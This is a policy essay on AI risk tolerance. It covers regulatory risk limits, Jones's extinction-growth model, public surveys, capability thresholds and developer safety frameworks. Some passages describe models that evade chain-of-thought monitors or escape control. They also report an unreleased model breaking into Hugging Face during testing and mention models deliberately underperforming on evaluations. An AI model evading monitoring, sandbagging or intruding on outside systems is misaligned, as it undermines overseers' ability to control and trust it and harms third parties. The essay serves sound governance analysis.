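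| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, per flight-hour | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The aviation limit is less strict than it looks, because it applies to each hour that one aircraft flies. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and only just met the limit would have such a failure about once in twenty years.

The range of dangers that a limit covers matters as much as the unit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total risk. If a company announced a limit of one in 10,000 for "cyber risk", the public would learn little unless the company also said which attacks it was counting and over what period.

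Many regulators agree that a yearly risk of one in a million is acceptable for any one person. They probably copied this figure from each other, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that it is right. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills a hundred times as many people to be ten thousand times less likely. It allows a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, but only one in a billion for an accident that kills a thousand.

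### What does not carry over to AI

Observing a system for a billion flight-hours to check a limit of one failure in that time would take too long, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. They use tests and service records to find how often each part fails, then multiply the probabilities. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion flight-hours.

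AI developers have hardly any such records. Koessler and colleagues explain that risk estimates for AI therefore rest mostly on modelling and expert judgment, which are less reliable. Neither companies nor governments can estimate the risk well alone, because each has only part of the information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

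The multiplication also requires the failures to be independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a trick that gets past its safeguards in one conversation will probably work in many others. Suppose each of a million people faces a one-in-a-million chance a year of being killed by an AI system. If these risks are independent, about one person dies each year, but if they are perfectly correlated, all million die together about once in a million years, and nobody dies in the other years.

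Each person's risk is the same in both cases and just meets the limit many regulators use for individuals. But under the Dutch formula, an accident with a million deaths must have a yearly chance below one in a million billion, so the correlated risk is a billion times too high. Dutch regulators wrote the formula for reactors, and the exact figure means little so far outside its range. Still, a limit on individual risk alone would treat the two cases as equal, so an AI limit also needs a rule about large accidents.

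Even a long record of accidents would be a poor guide to misuse, because attackers adapt. Estimating misuse largely means predicting what people will decide to do, and their decisions may change once they learn that the model exists and what it can find.

AI can also harm people who don't benefit from it. The US nuclear limits cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within fifty, and many of those people presumably use its electricity. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to cover the whole world, since companies sell globally and attackers can reach almost anything connected to the internet. A hospital in a country where the flaw-finder is not on sale would face the attacks but would not get the repairs. They point out that a limit on harm within twelve months would suit a company's planning but would not cover harm from a biological weapon that took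 several years to build.

### Three value judgments

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not determine where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues identify three further choices, each of which depends on values.

Whoever sets a limit on risk must decide how to weigh harm against benefit. The more good an activity does, the more risk the limit can reasonably allow. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should always count when the limit is set. Guidance from other industries often says to ignore benefits once risk is above the unacceptable level, but they interpret this as advice about applying an existing limit. Separating the two steps is useful because a developer that could cite benefits each time the limit was applied would have a reason to exceed it with every new model. Whoever sets the limit must also decide which benefits to include. Benefits to hospitals clearly count,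 but it is less clear that the developer's profits do, or its country's lead over a rival.

Regulators also have to decide how much the cost of safeguards should matter. A regulator could allow more risk wherever safety is expensive, or it could set an upper limit regardless of cost and consider cost only below that limit, as HSE does. The choice matters a great deal for open-weight models, because nobody has a cheap way to keep safeguards on a model that strangers can alter. Under the first approach, that expense is a reason to accept more risk from open models. Under the second, a developer can't release a model's weights if doing so would exceed the limit.

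The last choice is how to treat uncertainty in the risk estimate. Suppose the limit is a one-in-10,000 chance a year of a major blackout. The developer's best estimate for the flaw-finder is one in 50,000, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The developer would release the model if it went by the best estimate, but not if it went by the pessimistic end of the range, which is one in 5,000. The choice depends on whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to withhold a safe one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. They would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, because the risk estimates are so poor.

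### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tried to calculate how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He published a later version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in an economics journal.

In the simplest version of the model, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Each year, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity's chance of having survived has fallen to e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the value of living at the new level of consumption.

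Jones writes v(c) for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year with the AI costs δ × v(c) in expected loss of life and brings g in growth. Society should keep going while the gain is larger, and stop when the two are equal:

v(c) = g/δ

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less. Jones assumes the AI raises growth to 10% a year. If it also brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v reaches 10.

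How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure that with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 2, for example, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. When γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become 55 times richer before v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's v of 6, and society should not start the AI under any of the three values of γ.

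Even unlimited wealth changes little when γ is 2 or more, because there is then a limit to the wellbeing a person can get from a year of life. With a γ of 2, the model puts life at today's consumption at 6 units of wellbeing and life at infinite consumption at 7. A person should therefore refuse a gamble for infinite wealth if the chance of extinction is above one in seven. AI that helps people live longer is an exception, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can make even large existential risks worth bearing.

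### Objections to the model

Jones calls his two values for the yearly risk "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. With a γ of 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from forty years of AI to none. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction to within a factor of two, so the model can't be used to set a limit, but it shows which disagreements matter. Of two people who agree about every technical fact, one may accept a 33% risk and the other only 2%, because the first cares much more about becoming very rich.

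The simple model also treats society as a single person. Jones himself points out that poorer people gain more from growth and so would be more willing to take the gamble, while richer people have more reason to refuse. Extinction would kill both groups, so they cannot each have the level of risk they prefer.

Another problem with the model is that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so nobody can wait and learn. Tom Houlden added the option of a pause in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post that explains and extends the model. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had produced suboptimal answers. With the error corrected, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

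The simple model also leaves out safeguards, so the only way to reduce the danger is to stop sooner. In a 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that somebody will build the AI and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones calculates the share of GDP to spend by multiplying how well the spending works, the size of the risk, and the value of life relative to consumption. With cautious guesses, he gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give the exact right figure (Gilson, 2026).

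Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They consider a risk of extinction that starts near zero and grows over time, and find that a benevolent planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid it. Even when they cap the risk at a level that seems almost negligible, the planner would still give up a substantial share. That share is larger if AI would make growth fast, or if the planner is patient, since most of the danger comes later. Economists are therefore far from a consensus on Jones's accepted risks of 2% to 33%.

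### Precautionary arguments

Supporters of precaution object to basing the decision on a probability that nobody knows. They argue that a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm. Some regulators already tend towards precaution. Behrens and Özcan report that Denmark's food authority emphasises it for high-risk products to prevent harm.

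One argument for precaution is that it keeps options open. A developer can hold the flaw-finder back for a year and release it when it knows more, but it cannot recall the weights once it publishes them. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since gangs may attack hospitals during the delay that the tool could have helped protect. So the argument supports a delay only while somebody is using the time to learn about the risk or reduce it.

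A stricter rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, some outcomes are intolerable, and gains above a secure minimum matter little. The last condition resembles a high γ in Jones's model, where extra wealth soon stops mattering. Extinction from AI may satisfy all three conditions for people who are already comfortable. The case is weaker for poor people, because they do not yet have a secure minimum.

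The rule helps much less with the flaw-finder, because the worst case is a wave of attacks on hospitals whether the developer releases it or withholds it. If the developer withholds it, a gang could still find the same flaws another way and carry out the attacks. Precaution favours restriction most clearly when the worst outcome of restricting is far milder than the worst outcome of releasing.

### How much risk the public would accept

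*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked 933 Australians how much risk from AI they would accept. Of the respondents, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where a passenger's risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer.

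The "4,000 times" in the title compares aviation's safety record with forecasts of AI catastrophe. Those forecasts range from 2% to 12% by 2100 and are informed guesses, so the multiple is only a rough figure. The answers about trade-offs are more useful, though not fully consistent. A 1% risk of catastrophe is far higher than aviation-level safety would allow, yet only half of the respondents refused it when the question offered a benefit in return. Fischhoff's point about options would lead one to expect this.

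Those who refused were also turning down a gamble that looks very good for their own life expectancy. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of dying shortens life by 0.4 years on average, and the reward was twenty years. By Jones's reasoning about longer lives, they should have accepted. They may have been thinking of their children and later generations, or they may object to anybody gambling with other people's lives. They may also distrust AI developers, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and the explanations imply different limits on acceptable risk. Better oversight might make people accept more risk if distrust is the main reason, but it would not if they object to the gamble itself.

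Other recent polls measured how dangerous people think AI is, not how much danger they would accept. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Australians think AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. This may mean that voters tolerate the risk, as an analyst in Starr's tradition might conclude, but it may equally mean that they have little idea what they could do about it, or have more pressing worries such as rent.

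Developers could themselves ask the public what level of risk is acceptable before setting their limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades how companies arrive at their risk tolerance. One framework, whose categories and threshold names match OpenAI's, scored 0% on this measure. The assessors found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable, or had compared its approach with the norms of other industries.

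## Turning a limit on risk into a capability threshold

Once somebody has set a limit on risk, a developer needs to know whether a model exceeds it. Nobody can test directly for the probability of a disaster, so Koessler and colleagues propose a method for turning the limit into something testers can measure.

### From the limit to the test

The method has four steps:

1. State a risk threshold, such as the largest increase in the yearly probability of a given harm that anybody will accept from the model.
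2. Draw up risk models, which are maps of the paths from the model's abilities to the harm. A path includes everything else the harm requires, such as an attacker with a motive and a poorly defended target.
3. Use the risk models to find the ability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That ability becomes the capability threshold.
4. Test each new model, and decide mainly by whether it has reached the capability threshold.

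The developer therefore estimates risk when it sets the threshold, and mostly measures capabilities when it evaluates a model. Mapping every path to harm is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios.

Capability thresholds are a compromise between what matters and what people can measure. Risk matters most but is the hardest to measure. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and the developer can forecast it early. The EU's AI Act uses it to select models for closer scrutiny, with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability is a better guide, and capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

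When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict. For example, an AI that finds software flaws could in principle be used to black out a city, but it adds little risk if the grid's operators keep their control systems off the internet.

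### Deciding by the risk estimate itself

Other industries mostly estimate the risk of an activity and compare it directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing the same for AI. The developer estimates the harm itself, so it does not waste effort on a capability that turns out to be harmless. Risk estimates also put different dangers in the same unit. A developer that sets its cyber and biological capability thresholds separately might unknowingly accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other.

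A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company with an attractive new model to decide that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. And a regulator that limits risk does not have to prescribe particular safeguards, so companies can look for cheaper and better ones.

The main argument against this approach is that the estimates are unreliable, especially for the worst harms, which are rare and may be ones nobody has thought of. A company that has to keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors or dividing the estimate among several assessors. One could estimate how much the model helps attackers plan a biological weapon, another how much it helps them acquire the materials, and so on up to the weapon's release.

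Another objection is that general-purpose models resemble electricity, which has countless consequences that no power company can foresee or should answer for. Koessler and colleagues accept this concern but think regulators can address it by specifying which effects count. A limit might cover attacks people carry out with the model but not hardship among workers it replaces. Agreeing on an acceptable level of risk is also difficult, but every decision to release a model already implies one.

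Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates as a second check rather than as the sole basis for a decision. If a model's estimated risk exceeds the limit while its capabilities are still below the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests. This check could catch a threshold that was wrong from the start or has become outdated.

The proposal is less firm when a company finds that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk. The company may still keep the threshold if the capability is very beneficial or if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. Since all the estimates are doubtful, a company can nearly always cite the second reason. Companies that use capability thresholds are also still tempted to produce low risk estimates. They face this temptation earlier, when they set the thresholds, though they may not yet have a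 finished model to sell.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. Without the model, 100 groups attempt such an attack each year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the yearly probability of a successful attack is about 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.01%.

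With the model's help, each attempt has a 20-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The yearly probability rises to about 0.2%, so the model adds 0.19 percentage points, nineteen times the limit. If safeguards stop 95% of the groups from getting the model's help, and those groups continue at the old success rate, the added risk falls to 5% of 0.19, or 0.0095 percentage points. This is below the limit, so the developer may release the model.

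The developer finds the capability thresholds by working backwards from the risk limit. Without safeguards, the added risk reaches the limit when the success rate with the model's help is 2 in a million, double the old rate. With safeguards that stop 95%, it reaches the limit at 21 in a million. So a model that brings the success rate above 2 in a million needs the safeguards, and one that brings it above 21 in a million can't be released without better safeguards.

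The result is very sensitive to the inputs.

| What changes | Success rate with the model's help, per million | Groups that the safeguards stop | Risk added per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 95% | 0.0095 |
| The success rate is ten times higher than estimated | 200 | 95% | 0.0995 |
| The safeguards work less well | 20 | 90% | 0.019 |
| The model's fame doubles the attempts to 200 | 20 | 95% | 0.029 |

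Nobody has measured the success rate, so a tenfold underestimate would not be surprising, and it would raise the added risk to almost ten times the limit. Even a 10% underestimate would exceed the limit. To allow for a tenfold underestimate, the developer would need either safeguards that stop 99.5% of the groups or an upper threshold of about 2 in a million instead of 21.

The developer also has to turn "21 in a million" into something that testers can observe, and this is probably the hardest step. An attack has several stages, each with its own chance of failure. If there are five and the model helps equally with all of them, success at each stage has to rise only 1.8-fold for overall success to rise twentyfold. A test of one stage would have to be sensitive enough to detect an improvement of that size.

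### How developers write their thresholds

None of the twelve developers covered by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* publishes the probability and severity of the scenarios behind its thresholds. Most describe in words the abilities that would meet a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. As of April 2025, it had not specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

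| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
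| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

The flaw-finder would probably be High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules would then require safeguards before release but would not forbid it.

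Words such as "meaningful" leave a threshold open to very different readings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, notes that the High level in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or enabling all of them. These readings differ by a factor of 10,000, and in the worked example a factor of ten was enough to exceed the limit. The Berkeley thresholds are at least definite, because they specify 25 percentage points. The post also objects that the High level in cybersecurity requires automation, although a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it replaced them.

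The same post argues that misuse is a relatively minor danger when a company runs the model itself and can withdraw it, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and be noticed. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but less reassuring for contagious diseases, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It has three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers little beyond what people can already find or do. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical levels almost word for word.

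The document also sets tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release may address the problem better than tests beforehand. OpenAI removed a similar risk from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 but includes manipulation in this document, which it wrote to comply with the law.

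Google DeepMind sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, with only one per danger in most fields. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company links these levels to a heightened risk of severe harm but defines neither term. It is more precise about protecting models from theft, tying its levels to a security scale from the research institute RAND. For models that might pursue their own aims, it calls its levels illustrative and gives no rule for accepting the risk.

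Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. It describes how this could happen and names an ability that would make it possible, such as solving complex hacking exercises as well as a professional. Meta's framework comes closer than the others to the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend, though it doesn't use probabilities. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only when the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, so the commitment depends on what other tools can do.

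Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. Its yellow lines are early warnings that give the developer time to prepare before it has to stop, like the lower of two levels in other frameworks. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. Red lines mark intolerable risk, and the framework calls for suspending the development or deployment of a model that passes one. These red lines are capability thresholds, closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to an outright ban on a use.

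### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the first threshold is about 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for damage. An attack on hospital software that killed 60 patients would count as severe harm only under the second definition.

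OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy legal requirements. In the Preparedness Framework, it chose a high bar so that the worst dangers would get enough attention, and it says it deals with smaller harms elsewhere.

The capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are nearly identical in the two documents, which is harder to explain. Under Koessler and colleagues' method, a developer that starts counting smaller disasters should normally set a lower capability threshold, because a less able model could cause them. OpenAI could reply that a novice with a known pathogen might kill fifty people or five thousand, so the same ability could lead to either outcome. It could also accept a higher probability for the smaller harm. But OpenAI gives no acceptable probability in either document, so nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI seems to have kept its existing thresholds.

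### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and, according to OpenAI, no longer suited the systems it was building. One reason was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, since a safeguard that depends on an estimate of a model's ability won't be applied when the estimate is too low.

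OpenAI had apparently still not published the new version by early December. It said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes some of those practices. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

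OpenAI has proposed a different kind of threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested on 30 November that the industry's first shared threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Under the proposal, models would be compared partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

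Like computing power, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is cheap to measure and not tied to one danger. But it similarly does not show whether a model can attack a power grid or whether the model's monitors would notice, so developers would still need other tests, as OpenAI accepts. A shared measure might still help with competition. OpenAI argues that common standards would let a developer be cautious without falling behind its rivals, and cites what it lost by pausing in September.

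### From a test result to a finding

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold such as High takes judgment as well as test scores. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests that approximate the dangerous ability, each with a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders, which considers both the scores and the quality of the tests. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

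Suppose the flaw-finder's developer treats breaking into 60% of its mock networks as a warning, and the model breaks into 70%. The group might still conclude that the model is below the threshold if no staff were defending the networks. If the model had scored 50%, the group might worry that testers had given it poor tools.

OpenAI tries to reduce that second kind of error. Its testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to bring out the model's abilities. If a model seems to be deliberately underperforming, one of OpenAI's options is to assume a cautious upper estimate of its real ability.

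*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to relying on a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because a developer that wants to show a model is safe needs to know the most it could do. The developer can estimate this by adding a buffer to the test results. The 2025 framework mentioned no such buffer. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it includes appropriate safety margins, but doesn't say how large they are.

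Many tests can only rule a danger out. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a novice through the whole process, but one that answers them all may still fail to help a novice with practical problems such as poor technique or a contaminated sample. OpenAI acknowledges this asymmetry and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

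Adding safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous makes sense when a missing safeguard would cost much more than an unnecessary one. If unnecessary safeguards would cost £20 million and a missing safeguard would lead to £1 billion of damage, the developer should add the safeguards whenever it thinks the model has more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Waiting for proof would be foolish, especially if it takes months of laboratory work.

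But "cannot rule out" becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes the easy tests, they all get the same verdict, whether they are slightly or enormously dangerous. Precautions that may be unnecessary then burden legitimate users, and the developer has less reason to pay for a better test. The verdict is most useful as a temporary one, with deeper tests to follow. OpenAI used it this way with its model Astra. In August, the company thought Astra "may meet" the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further evaluations led the company to place the model at that level.

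### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with biological laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025.

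Four of the roughly 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the roughly 77 with only the internet (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete the sequence. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

The result counts against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into capable virologists. In July 2025, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, which this trial suggests may have been unnecessary for novices like these.

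However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The 95% confidence interval from those counts includes anything from AI cutting the success rate by about four-fifths to AI nearly tripling it. In the worked example, a 1.8-fold improvement at each stage made an attack twenty times more likely to succeed, and the trial can't rule out an improvement of that size in the laboratory.

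It also tested only part of the path to an attack, since nobody had to obtain a dangerous pathogen or release one. That could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is, depending on how much AI helps with the other parts. The trial did not include trained biologists, who might benefit more because they can tell good advice from bad. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and apparently nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, and a developer would need to repeat it with them before using it to justify relaxing safeguards.

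### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the organisation SaferAI first published in December 2025, grades twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a good deal using existing practices.

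OpenAI scored 16% for setting a risk tolerance, behind Meta at 22% and ahead of xAI at 13%. OpenAI got credit for describing severe harm in terms of deaths and dollars, but neither it nor any other company gives the probability of such harm that it would accept. Without that number, developers cannot complete the first step of the method Koessler and colleagues propose, and outsiders cannot tell whether a capability threshold is too strict or too lenient.

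The companies are similarly vague about safeguards. None commits to a measurable standard, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the model's refusals. In the worked example, the developer could release the model if its safeguards stopped 95% of the groups, but not if they stopped 90%. No company shows that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

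These grades measure what companies promise in writing, so a company that breaks detailed promises could outscore a careful one that publishes little. The assessors checked whether a framework contains a threshold, not whether the threshold is set at the right level. Scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The grades use an aspirational standard from industries with decades of accident records, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. They also cover Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

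The study also shows how easily a company can change its own thresholds. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and in August xAI published a final version without them. xAI may have had a good reason, since the thresholds could have been badly chosen. SaferAI's assessors argue that companies should publish a record of such changes and justify them, because outsiders otherwise cannot easily tell whether a company is fixing a bad threshold or backing away from a commitment.

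## Judging risk against what is already available

OpenAI and Meta both judge marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI's High threshold in biology counts only the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, and Meta promises to stop development only if its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. Critics think such comparisons could let the total risk grow without anyone deciding to accept it.

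### Two worlds and a choice of baseline

Marginal risk is a difference between two worlds:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

Nobody can observe the world both with and without a release, so any estimate of the risk it adds depends on what the developer assumes the world would be like without it. Analysts call this assumed world the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

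The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a gang using the flaw-finder succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into hospitals, and the developer will accept an increase of at most 10 percentage points over the baseline.

| What the gang would use instead | Success rate without the flaw-finder | Increase, in percentage points | Within the limit? |
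|---|---|---|---|
| Its own skill, with no AI and no internet | 2% | 28 | No |
| The internet, without AI | 6% | 24 | No |
| Any tool available in 2021 | 8% | 22 | No |
| The best current open-weight model | 22% | 8 | Yes |
| Rivals' current models | 27% | 3 | Yes |

The model and the hospitals are the same in every row.

Koessler and colleagues want developers to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. They also find it unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own models. If it does, a company that released a dangerous model last year can cite that model as evidence that the next one adds little risk.

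*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes baselines that exclude modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available, and reports that developers don't consistently specify which kind they use. OpenAI uses both in its Frontier Governance Framework. In Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons, it compares a model with the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline. Tier 1 for cyberattacks includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", which improve with every open-weight release.

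### The case for comparing

The idea became prominent in AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that studies of misuse often left out part of the comparison with existing technology. A study might show that a model answers a dangerous question, for example, without checking whether a search engine answers it too. They proposed six steps for assessing a threat:

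1. Specify who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared earlier research with these steps and concluded that it was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. This means that people who wanted to restrict open models had not yet made their case, though it doesn't show that the risk is small.

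The flaw-finder illustrates the argument for marginal risk. If the gang can already download a tool that is just as good, withholding the flaw-finder prevents no break-ins, and the company that makes the hospitals' software loses its forty repairs. A developer that looked only at the total number of break-ins might make the mistake of withholding the model anyway, because the total is high.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on whether models create risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, one of its criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have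 caused it at the same scale and cost with tools like those of 2021. An old type of attack can therefore count as new if a model makes it cheap enough for a teenager to carry out.

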